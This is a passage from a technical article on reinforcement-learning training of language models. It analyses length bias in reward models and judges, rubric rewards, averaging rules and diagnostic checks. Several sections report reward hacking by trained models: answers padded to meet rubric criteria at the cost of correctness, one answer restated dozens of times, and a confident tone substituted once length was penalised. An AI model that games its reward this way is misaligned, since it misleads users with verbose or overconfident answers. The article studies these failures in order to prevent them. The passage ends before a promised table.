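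The 2.0% is the least reliable of these figures, because the WebGPT model's responses after training were so long that few bins contained responses from both before and after. In a run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, responses averaged only 120 tokens and the share was 15.1%. The method also attributes to length anything that longer responses add, such as an extra example that readers would want, so the remaining 98% or 85% doesn't all come from padding.

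In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{L}{L^*}-1\right|$$

The target $L^*$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared the results with the starting model's responses. The table gives win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

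| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same, without the drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences. The last row is evidence that the annotators didn't simply like long answers, since on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight responses was longer than what the length formula produced and still won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model lengthened its answers by adding description. The third row fits this explanation, since on those two datasets responses without the penalty were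 longer and did worse.

On Stack, changing the reward model's training data was enough to reverse the trend in length. PPO with the balanced reward model produced responses of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and the annotators preferred them to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. But on RLCD, PPO with the balanced reward model still lengthened responses, from 59 to 82 tokens, and they won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

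### Reward models and judges since 2023

Recent reward models seem to favour length much less. Lamparth and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and scored them with five reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.17 for an older DeBERTa model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for four recent ones. Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, though with different prompts and policies.

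When Lamparth and colleagues pooled all prompts, the average size of the correlation was 0.32, three times the average within prompts. The pooled figure partly reflects differences between prompts, such as a tendency for prompts that call for long answers to receive high scores. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects training.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) instead measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the right answer is longer minus its accuracy when the right answer is shorter. The result of any such measure can depend on the prompts. In tests by Lamparth and colleagues, the correlation within prompts for a reward model from AllenAI was −0.06 on AlpacaEval but +0.03 on grade-school mathematics problems. For a small reward model from Skywork, it was +0.09 on AlpacaEval and −0.02 on the mathematics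 problems. A single number for a reward model's length bias can therefore have the wrong sign for the prompts in a particular training run.

Developers can tell an AI judge to ignore length, but that may not be enough. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave this instruction to seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. They altered the answers in twelve ways, most of which should not affect the verdict. Two of the alterations added padding, one to the worse answer and one to the better, because a judge may see padding as thoroughness or as long-windedness.

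Every typed decision model showed bias in at least three tests, and some in as many as eight. Emotional tone affected them most, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The language-model judges released in 2026 were less biased but cost 37 times as much. The higher cost matters in reinforcement learning, where a judge may have to grade a thousand responses per update.

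### Rubrics that reward adding things

A rubric is a checklist of weighted criteria. A judge model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose that, for a medical question, the correct dose is worth 4 points out of 10 and six related facts are worth 1 point each. A short answer with the correct dose and one related fact earns 0.5, while a long answer with all six facts but the wrong dose earns 0.6.

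*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that penalize unwanted content, so an extra sentence can easily gain points but rarely loses any.

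They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions with GRPO and a fairly accurate grader. Three frontier models then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric in hand, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the *untrained* model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the ratings changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
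|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Responses became much longer and contained more false claims. Longer responses met more of the criteria that reward content, but no more of those that penalize errors or unwanted content. Much of the added length was therefore verbosity, although the answers also became more complete. A more accurate grader roughly halved the loss of overall quality but couldn't eliminate it, because the grader was applying the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues made only one run per setting and didn't train with a reweighted rubric, so they present the rubric's imbalance only as a plausible cause.

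### Varying the reward under a fixed averaging rule

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly the reward depended on length and used the token mean throughout. They froze a value model trained to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct, then used its prediction as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

This reward favoured *short* responses. Score and length correlated at −0.43 among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. To correct this, Li and colleagues estimated how the score varied with length among equally correct responses, and subtracted that curve from the score. They tried four versions of the correction. In the table, the correction's strength is its spread within a group of eight responses, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and wrong responses. Accuracy is measured on the 2026 AIME competition,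 where the starting model scored 21.2%.

| Strength of correction | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% | 87 |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% | 141 |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 220 |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% | 257 |

Changing only the reward turned a one-third fall in response length into a one-third rise. Each version was run only once, and the runs differed in duration, so the exact percentages aren't comparable. But duration can hardly explain the change of direction, since the largest fall came in the shortest run. Length stayed flat in another run that also used the token mean but had a correctness checker as the reward.

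Removing a preference for short responses made responses longer. The correction evened out scores across lengths on average, but not separately for correct and wrong responses. In the version that Li and colleagues eventually adopted, longer responses still scored lower among correct answers (a correlation of −0.26) and higher among wrong ones (+0.22). Similar remaining correlations probably caused the growth in the last run.

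In that run, the average number of times a response stated its own answer rose from 1.8 to 68, and by the end 97% of training responses hit the limit of 5,120 tokens. Word-for-word repetition stayed at about 1%, so a filter for copied text would have missed the problem.

Li and colleagues stopped the drift by setting the reward to 1 if the corrected score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. Once a response passes the threshold, a higher score doesn't increase the reward, so changing the response's length brings little further gain. Length then stayed within 13% of its starting value in three runs of more than 300 steps. With the threshold but without the correction, responses shortened by 20% in 100 steps.

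### What a length correction can break

A simpler remedy is to subtract some reward for every token. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a recent reward model from Skywork. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four seeds for each penalty. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options.

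| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses, but the model also became less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which training that can no longer increase reward through one superficial trait increases it through another. Reward models tend to penalize hedging, which also lengthens responses, so a confident tone is a likely substitute for length.

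The drop in accuracy is statistically significant, although its size is uncertain (the 95% interval for the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%). The explanation is less certain, because stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward model favoured confidence in the trained model's responses. The penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way.

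Corrections can also fail because developers test them on responses pooled across prompts rather than on responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and all three Skywork models switched from favouring long responses to favouring short ones. A policy trained with GRPO would have had about as much length preference to exploit as before, but mostly for short responses.

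Removing a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations worked better, bringing the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models. But a similar correction in *One Bias After Another* raised the correlation for an AllenAI reward model from 0.37 to 0.44 on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark whose data differed from the data used to fit the correction.

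Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one. They construct four starting policies that have the same value on every such score, although training with the corrected reward helps some and harms others. Developers therefore have to examine responses from the trained policy and look at traits other than length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution.

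### Does the averaging rule amplify the preference?

The simple model used earlier to predict changes in length can also handle a reward that favours length. Let the reward be $R=Q+cL$, where $Q$ is the quality of the response and $c$ is the bonus per token, and suppose first that quality is unrelated to length. The change in mean length is again the covariance of length with the effective reward. With the mean reward as the baseline, this gives

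$$\text{token mean: }\ c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L)}{\mathbb{E}[L]}\qquad\qquad\text{per-response mean: }\ c\,\mathbb{E}[L]\Big(\mathbb{E}[L]\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1L\Big]-1\Big)$$

These formulas are derived here from the simple model and don't come from a published paper. Both rates are positive whenever $c$ is positive and lengths vary, so responses get longer under either rule.

Suppose half of the responses have 200 tokens and half have 800. The length bonus puts the short ones $300c$ below the baseline and the long ones $300c$ above it. The token mean divides both differences by 500, the mean length, giving effective rewards of $-0.6c$ and $+0.6c$. The per-response mean divides each by its own response's length, giving $-1.5c$ and $+0.375c$. The gap between the effective rewards is therefore wider under the per-response mean, and length grows at $281c$ instead of $180c$.

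The per-response mean also improves quality faster here, by the same factor of 1.56. The two rules therefore add the same length per unit of quality gained, despite what looks like amplification. The last column of the table gives this comparison for other distributions, where values below 1 mean that the per-response mean adds less length per unit of quality.

| Lengths | Token mean | Per-response mean | Length added per unit of quality, relative to token mean |
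|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 800, equally likely | 180c | 281c | 1.00 |
| 100, 300, 600 and 1,000, equally likely | 230c | 500c | 1.09 |
| Lognormal, mean and standard deviation 500 | 500c | 500c | 0.50 |
| 500 (90%) and 5,000 (10%) | 1,918c | 693c | 0.21 |

The two rates are equal for any lognormal distribution of lengths. If a few responses are far longer than the rest, as in the last row, the token mean makes length grow faster. So neither rule amplifies a length preference in general.

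If quality does depend on length, the two effects add up. In the running example, where the two shorter responses are correct and the two longer ones wrong, a reward for correctness alone makes responses shorter under both rules. When a correct answer is worth 1, a length bonus of 0.130 per 100 tokens cancels this effect under the token mean, and a bonus of 0.133 cancels it under the per-response mean. In this example, a small change in the reward matters far more than the choice of rule.

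Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the original GRPO does, can make even a tiny preference for length matter. If all four responses are equally good, their rewards differ only by the length bonus, and the division cancels $c$. The advantages are then −1.18, −0.59, +0.29 and +1.47, however small the bonus is. Li and colleagues saw a possible sign of this effect when they replaced the value-model baseline with group-relative advantages, which include this division. More than 90% of responses hit the token limit from step 150, compared with step 231 with the value model. Because the baseline changed too, the division may not be the only cause.

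The training experiments by Singhal, Li, Lamparth, Mahmoud and their colleagues compare different rewards but not different averaging rules. They show that the reward can change response length under a fixed averaging rule, but they do not test the calculation above.

### Preference training without sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model or newly sampled responses. Its loss for one pair is

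$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\Big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move from it. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient is proportional to $S^+-S^-$, the difference between the two scores. If the preferred response has 800 tokens and the rejected one 200, the preferred one receives 80% of the weight. SimPO, a variant from 2024, drops the starting model from the formula and divides each log-probability by the response's length. Each response then receives half of the weight, as under the per-response mean.

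The argument that dividing by length distorts the policy gradient doesn't carry over directly, because the pairs come from a fixed dataset and scores needn't average to zero over it. The case for the sum is instead that, as Lamparth and colleagues explain, the summed log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ acts as an implicit reward for which the trained policy is optimal. This relationship no longer holds if the log-ratio is divided by length.

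The sum doesn't prevent verbosity. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can produce responses longer than those in its training data. Their remedy, R-DPO, keeps the sum and adds a length term to the loss. If training reaches its ideal optimum, this is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty per token from the implicit reward. R-DPO corrects the reward, while SimPO changes how tokens are weighted. Later variants, such as SamPO and LMPO, also modify the loss to control length. Lamparth and colleagues survey all four methods, so the gap in the evidence applies here too. A policy that gives shorter responses may still have picked up another superficial habit.

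## Finding the cause when responses grow longer

A rising length curve looks much the same whether the averaging rule, the reward or something else in the training setup is causing it. The four checks below help separate these causes. The first two need only logs from the existing run, and the other two need new runs.

### Split the length log by outcome

The first step is to log average length separately for correct responses, wrong responses and responses that hit the token limit, along with each group's share of all responses. A truncated response's recorded length is the limit, so the average stops showing growth once many responses reach it. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore tracks the share of completed responses, which fell as responses grew.

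The next step is to compare response length with accuracy on held-out problems. *What Broke & Why* advises suspecting the averaging rule if length gradually increases while accuracy stays flat. That pattern is a good reason to investigate, but a reward that favours length can also produce it.

If the extra length makes answers more accurate, it isn't verbosity. But length and accuracy can also rise together without one causing the other. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained translation models three times with a penalty for drifting from the starting model and three times without it. Without the penalty, responses eventually grew longer, but much of the gain in translation quality came before that growth. The penalty held length down without preventing the gain.

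Accuracy can also rise because fewer responses are truncated. In an experiment from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of responses initially hit an 8,000-token limit. Training accuracy rose from the start, but accuracy among *complete* responses fell sharply during the first 100 steps. Suppose 60% of responses finish and 60% of those are correct, which gives an overall accuracy of 36%. If 90% later finish but only half of those are correct, overall accuracy rises to 45%.

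It also helps to measure length on a fixed set of easy prompts, because extra tokens on problems the model could already solve are among the most direct signs of verbosity in a training log. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracked problems that the model solved in every attempt at the start of training. Responses to these problems still grew longer, in both the training and test sets. Words such as "however" and "wait" also became more frequent as responses lengthened, on both easy and hard test problems.

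### Compare the predicted change with the observed one

The simple model from earlier predicts that mean length changes in proportion to $\mathrm{Cov}(L,R)$ under the token mean and to $-\mathrm{Cov}(R,1/L)$ under the per-response mean. You can estimate both covariances from logged lengths and rewards by computing them among the responses to each prompt, then averaging over prompts.

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) logs a similar quantity, the correlation between length and correctness within each group of responses. In its runs with length penalties, shorter responses were more often correct at first, but this negative correlation later weakened. Covariance is more useful for predicting length, because a correlation gives a group whose lengths differ by ten tokens as much weight as one whose lengths differ by thousands.

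Comparing the formulas' predictions for the rule in use and for the alternative can help narrow down the cause. If the formulas predict growth under both rules, changing the rule probably won't stop it. If they predict growth only under the rule in use, that rule is a likely cause. If they predict growth under neither, the cause probably lies in something the formulas leave out, such as clipping or the effect of one prompt's updates on responses to another.

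The size of the predicted change depends on the step size, which is hard to translate from a real optimiser. Comparing length with accuracy avoids this problem. Under the token mean with rewards of 0 and 1, the simple model gives, for each prompt,

$$\text{change in mean length}=(\bar L_+-\bar L_-)\times\text{change in accuracy}$$

where $\bar L_+$ and $\bar L_-$ are the mean lengths of correct and wrong responses. If correct responses are 300 tokens longer and accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, length should rise by 30 tokens. A rise of several hundred tokens needs another explanation. This check works only over short stretches of training, because the model eventually writes responses longer than any in the original sample.

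The covariance estimates are noisy. Suppose lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, half of the responses are correct, and a batch has 128 prompts with eight responses each. The standard error of the average covariance is about 33. If correct responses are 300 tokens longer, the true covariance is 75, so one batch may not be enough to determine even its sign. Averaging over ten batches reduces the error to about 11. Estimating $\mathrm{Cov}(R,1/L)$ can take more data, because a few very short responses may dominate the estimate.

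Logs are even less useful for determining whether the length-weighted update raises or lowers the success rate. In the example Schwab used to test this, it would take about 490 million responses to shrink the guaranteed 95% interval to the size of the effect.

### Change only the divisor

A training experiment gives stronger evidence than logs if the runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, clipping, token limit and reward, so that only the averaging rule differs. When Tang and colleagues switched from summing token losses to averaging them within each response, they also dropped the penalty for departing from the reference model and restarted from a base model that they had retrained on shortened correct responses. Comparing response lengths before and after the switch therefore can't isolate the effect of dividing by response length.

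The two runs should also make updates of the same size. In the running example, the constant divisor gives each token a weight of 0.00025 and the token mean gives it 0.0005, so the two gradients point in the same direction but the first is half as long. With plain gradient descent, switching from the first rule to the second is the same as doubling the learning rate. Switching to the per-response mean changes both the size and the direction of the gradient, so a comparison without matched update sizes mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of a different learning rate.

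Adam cancels most constant factors in the gradient, but only after a delay, because it divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. At the usual setting, that average covers about 1,000 steps. If someone switches from a plain sum to the per-response mean when responses have 500 tokens, and keeps Adam's stored averages, the new gradients are about 500 times smaller. After 1,000 steps, the updates would still be about 300 times too small. Length would barely change because the model was barely being updated, but the new rule would seem to have fixed the growth in length.

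The updates can be matched by measuring both gradients on the same large batch and multiplying one policy loss by a constant that makes their norms equal. Scaling the loss is better than scaling the learning rate because it also preserves the balance between the policy loss and any reference-model penalty. Both runs should start with fresh Adam averages. In Schwab's artificial task, the multiplier needed to match the first updates was 1.03 without dividing by length, 6.17 when dividing by each attempt's length, and 93 when dividing by the mean length.

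The per-response mean and the token mean still differ in gradient noise after their gradients are matched in size. *EviRover* (2026) measures the effective number of responses in an update as one divided by the sum of their squared shares. In the running example, this gives 4 under the per-response mean and 2.7 under the token mean. Adam takes smaller steps in a consistent direction when gradients are noisier, so some difference in effective learning rate remains.

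The comparison is therefore worth repeating at two or three learning rates. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* compared success rates at two learning rates. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the per-response mean beat the token mean at both, by 4.3 and 3.4 points, but with the 4-billion-parameter model the better rule depended on the learning rate. The better rule also depended on the step size in Schwab's artificial task, where reward averaged over the whole run was higher without the division when the step size was halved, but higher with it at the original and doubled step sizes.

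Each rule also needs several seeds. Li, Li and colleagues used a frozen value model as the reward and ran one setting three times, getting final AIME accuracies of 20.0%, 23.8% and 20.0%. Response length can vary as much between seeds. If its standard deviation across seeds is 100 tokens and each rule is run with three seeds, a difference of less than about 230 tokens between the rules' mean lengths could easily be chance. Using the same prompt order for both rules removes some of this variation.

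Schwab's control with equal lengths is an easy way to test the code. When every response has the same length, all the averaging rules should produce the same training curve once the updates are matched. If they don't, something in the code besides the divisor has changed.

### Cross the rule with the reward

The next step is to keep the averaging rule fixed and remove the reward's dependence on length. With a correctness checker, this means switching off any length penalty or bonus. With a reward model, it means correcting the score for length and then confirming that length no longer predicts the score among equally good responses to the same prompt.

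Changing the reward can greatly affect response length. When Li, Li and colleagues used the value model's raw score, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps, whereas the corrected score with a pass mark kept length fairly steady. The raw-score run used an earlier training setup, so the change in score may not account for the whole difference. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that responses shrank almost to nothing with ordinary GRPO and an outcome reward, grew without bound with a rubric reward and no length penalty, and stayed stable with both the rubric reward and the penalty.

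Training with all four combinations of two rules and two rewards separates the effects of the rule and the reward. The numbers below are invented and give the change in average length, in tokens, after 300 steps from the same checkpoint.

| | Reward favours length | Reward ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response mean | +700 | +200 |
| Token mean | +450 | +50 |

The reward's preference for length adds 500 tokens under the per-response mean and 400 under the token mean, so its main effect is the average, 450. The per-response mean adds 250 tokens when the reward prefers length and 150 when it doesn't, so the averaging rule's main effect is 200. The interaction is 500 minus 400, or 100 tokens, which would mean that the per-response mean amplifies the reward's preference. The remaining 50 tokens in the bottom right cell come from neither source. They may reflect longer reasoning that helps,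 or one of the causes discussed below.

With three seeds per cell and a standard deviation of 100 tokens between seeds, the 95% margin of error is about 133 tokens for each main effect and 266 for the interaction. These twelve runs would therefore establish both main effects but not the amplification. Halving the interaction's margin would take about four times as many runs.

A main effect can also hide a strong interaction. If the per-response mean lengthens responses by 200 tokens with one reward and shortens them by 200 with the other, its main effect is zero, even though the choice of averaging rule changes length under both rewards. It is therefore best to look at the four cells before averaging them.

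### How the trainer treats truncated responses

A token limit discourages length more strongly when more responses reach it. *PAEC* (2026) set a limit of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of responses hit it at first, and that share fell during training, which suggests that the model adapted to the limit. To keep this effect small, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* used a limit of 16,000 tokens, which fewer than 10% of responses exceeded at the start, and switched off extra penalties for overlong responses.

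Overlong filtering, which removes truncated responses from the loss, can reverse the direction in which training pushes response length. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens and a model writes correct responses of 400 and 800 tokens, a wrong one of 300, and one that hits the limit. If correct responses score 1 and the other two score 0, $\mathrm{Cov}(L,R)$ is −12.5, so the token mean shortens responses. If the filter removes the truncated response, the covariance among the other three is about +67, and responses get longer.

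Filtering also lets a model avoid the penalty for a wrong answer on a hard problem by running into the length limit, because a filtered response gets an advantage of zero instead of a negative one.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, saw this kind of growth when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems. The more truncated responses they masked, the faster length grew and the closer it came to the limit. In one version, they excluded wrong and repetitive responses from masking and masked 30% of the remaining truncated ones. Responses lengthened about as fast as when they masked all truncated responses, and training was more stable. In the Skywork experiments, where responses were getting shorter, masking slowed the decline.

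Other results are less consistent. *An Empirical Study* found that masking overlong responses had a relatively limited effect on length. In *Part I* (2025), which trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, filtering overlong responses made the model's responses longer with a 20,000-token limit but shorter with an 8,000-token limit. The paper suggests that the lower limit encourages concise answers, but without filtering, truncated responses are scored as wrong, which should discourage length even more. The direction of the effect is therefore worth testing in each setup.

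*DAPO* adds a soft penalty that starts before the length limit. With its settings, the penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows linearly to 1 point at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer earns 1 point, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens keeps half a point. In *DAPO*'s cumulative series of runs, filtering out truncated responses raised the AIME score from 30 to 36, and the soft penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. But *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) got better results without filtering in its last stage of mathematics training, when the limit was 32,000 tokens. A better score after changing the treatment of truncated responses doesn't show that the averaging rule was at fault.

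### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The standard measure of how far a model has drifted from the reference model, usually the starting model, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that each token's term in the common estimate of this divergence is never negative, so a penalty summed over tokens accumulates over a response.

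If the trainer subtracts the sum of the per-token divergences from the reward, each additional token lowers the reward on average. Suppose the penalty's coefficient is 0.01 and the divergence averages 0.05 per token. An extra 1,000 tokens then lower the reward by 0.5 points, half the reward for a correct answer. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) recommends dividing the sum by the response's length to remove this incentive to write less.

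GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss, where trainers usually apply it directly to the token probabilities. The penalty pulls the model toward the reference model's behavior, including its typical response length. This restrains growth if the reference model writes short responses, but it could also make responses harder to shorten.

Most evidence indicates that the penalty restrains growth. *MT-R1-Zero* has the cleanest comparison because it changed only the penalty. Li, Huang and colleagues also saw much more growth without the penalty, but they raised the upper clipping limit at the same time.

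In a more extreme case, Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four problems it never solved, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. Responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. They attribute this to the lower penalty on short responses, but that explanation is incomplete, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero while the model still equals the reference. Something else must have moved the model first, possibly Adam turning tiny numerical errors into full-sized steps.

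### Padding after the answer

Text after the final answer, such as the garbled text in Tang and colleagues' run, is easy to miss if the log records only total length. You can detect it by cutting each response right after its first complete answer and grading what remains. If the reward doesn't change, the removed tokens weren't needed to earn it.

Responses sometimes grow longer because the model has stopped ending them properly. *Part I* found that, in models already tuned to follow instructions, a growing share of overlong responses repeated themselves without ending. Overlong filtering reduced that share and kept it low, even though filtering can lengthen responses in other ways. Repetition therefore needs to be logged separately from response length.

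### Prompts that become harder

Average length can also rise because the training prompts have changed. Li, Huang and colleagues compared two sets of programming problems. Responses to the harder problems started out about as long as responses to the easier ones, or shorter, but grew faster and ended up longer.

Difficulty doesn't always lengthen responses, though. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three small sets of competition problems that the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter on all three sets as accuracy improved.

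The mix of prompts in training batches can change even if the dataset doesn't. *DAPO* discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples others to fill the batch. As the model improves, harder prompts that it has begun to solve replace easy ones. This alone can raise the average length in the training log. Generating responses to the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint, with a token limit high enough that few are truncated, removes this effect.

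## Choosing an averaging rule: results for accuracy and stability

In Schwab's artificial task, an update that initially pointed in the wrong direction still trained the better policy, so choosing an averaging rule requires training results as well as theory. The training results are less decisive than the theoretical arguments, because in most comparisons on mathematics the rules score within a point or two of each other, and their ranking changes from model to model.

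### The case for each rule

Dividing by a constant gives an estimate of the policy gradient up to a fixed factor, so it is the natural choice when the only goal is to maximise expected reward. The updates are noisy, however, because long responses dominate each one. The clearest success for this rule is the Falcon Perception model's better result on the most crowded images.

The token mean has the same relative weights within a batch. *DAPO* uses it so that long solutions keep their influence, and tests it by adding one change at a time to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model. Switching to the token mean raised the score on the 30-problem 2024 AIME from 41% to 42%, a gain of less than a third of a problem and the smallest from the five changes. *DAPO* presents steadier training and healthier growth in length as the main benefits of the token mean.

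The per-response mean limits how much any one response contributes to the update, so a single long, incorrect response can't dominate a batch. If gradient noise grows in proportion to response length, this rule also has the least relative noise of the three. However, it can change the direction of the update, and it favours short correct answers.

Lambert notes that practitioners often prefer the rule with the best numerical stability or the least variance in the loss. Loss variance is a poor guide here, because under the per-response mean the logged loss starts at zero for every group, however noisy the gradient is.

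### How much of a difference could be chance?

He, Luo and colleagues, who proposed VL Norm, compared the rules while keeping the advantage formula, clipping and batch size the same. They trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles and mathematics problems, using 128 prompts per batch and ten responses per prompt. The table gives the accuracy of the best checkpoint, in percent. The token limit was 3,072 except where noted.

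| | Per-response mean | Token mean | Constant divisor | VL Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 84.7 |
| Countdown, 3B, limit 8,192 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 89.8 |
| Countdown, 7B | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics, 3B | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics, 3B, limit 8,192 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

VL Norm has the best result in five of the six rows, but small gaps in the table may not reflect real differences between the rules. The token mean and the constant divisor differ only in the overall size of the update, and Adam removes most of that difference, yet their scores on Countdown are 1.4 to 2.2 points apart.

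VL Norm used $\alpha=1$ on Countdown, so its update for each group points in the same direction as the per-response mean's. It finished 3.6 points ahead of the per-response mean in the first row and 0.6 behind in the third. Either the size of the update matters more than expected with Adam, or gaps of a few points are ordinary variation between runs. In both cases, the per-response mean's lead of 1.1 to 3.3 points over the token mean on Countdown is weak evidence about how to weight long responses.

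The choice of $\alpha$ also makes VL Norm look slightly better. Its mathematics results used $\alpha=0.75$. With $\alpha=1$, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.6 on mathematics, slightly lower than with the per-response mean.

To measure steadiness, He, Luo and colleagues correlated test accuracy with the training step. Averaged over the six settings, the correlation was 0.98 for VL Norm, 0.85 for the token mean, 0.78 for the per-response mean and 0.72 for the constant divisor. A run that learns quickly and then levels off also gets a low correlation, and on Countdown the per-response mean learned fast for about 300 steps before slowing down. Its lower correlation therefore may not contradict the claim that it is steadier than the token mean.

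Better evidence for its steadiness comes from entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. On Countdown, entropy often spiked under the token mean and the constant divisor, and accuracy tended to drop suddenly at the same time. On mathematics, entropy did not differ significantly between the rules in experiments by He, Luo and colleagues.

### The better rule changes with the model

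*Part I* compared the token mean with the per-response mean on two versions of Qwen3-8B. With the base model, the token mean learned faster and reached higher accuracy, especially on hard problems. With the version already tuned to follow instructions, the per-response mean did better on most datasets. The paper suggests that tuned models already reason reliably and don't need equal token weights, but this mostly restates the result. The tuned models also had little to gain from training, improving by only about 2% in the paper's baseline runs.

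*Balanced Aggregation* found a similar flip between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B. The first is a base model and the second a tuned one, so the two papers agree. It also proposes a mixed rule, which works as follows:

1. Split the responses to a prompt into those with positive and those with negative advantages.
2. Take a token mean within each part.
3. Multiply each mean by its part's share of the responses, and add the two.

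In the running example, the correct responses have 100 and 300 tokens and the wrong ones have 600 and 1,000. This rule gives each pair half the weight and splits it between the two responses in proportion to length, so the shares are 12.5%, 37.5%, 18.75% and 31.25%. The longest response gets 31.25% instead of the 50% it gets under the token mean. The rule therefore limits the influence of long failures without making every response count equally.

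The rule also has a property that the paper doesn't mention. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the samples are fresh and the group is large. The scores of the correct responses then contribute $\nabla J$ in total, and those of the wrong responses contribute $-\nabla J$, because scores average to zero. The advantages are $1-J$ and $-J$, where $J$ is the success rate. With mean lengths $\bar L_+$ and $\bar L_-$ for correct and wrong responses, the expected update for one prompt is

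$$\frac{(1-J)\,\nabla J}{\bar L_+}+\frac{(-J)(-\nabla J)}{\bar L_-}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{\bar L_+\,\bar L_-}\,\nabla J$$

This is a positive multiple of the policy gradient, so within a prompt Balanced Aggregation keeps the right direction, unlike the per-response mean. The token mean also has the right direction in large batches. If Balanced Aggregation beats the token mean, the reason must be lower noise, a different balance between prompts, or the combination of clipping and reused samples.

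In the paper, both models were trained for 500 steps on each of two mathematics datasets, DAPO-17k and Polaris, with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over six benchmarks at the best and last checkpoints.

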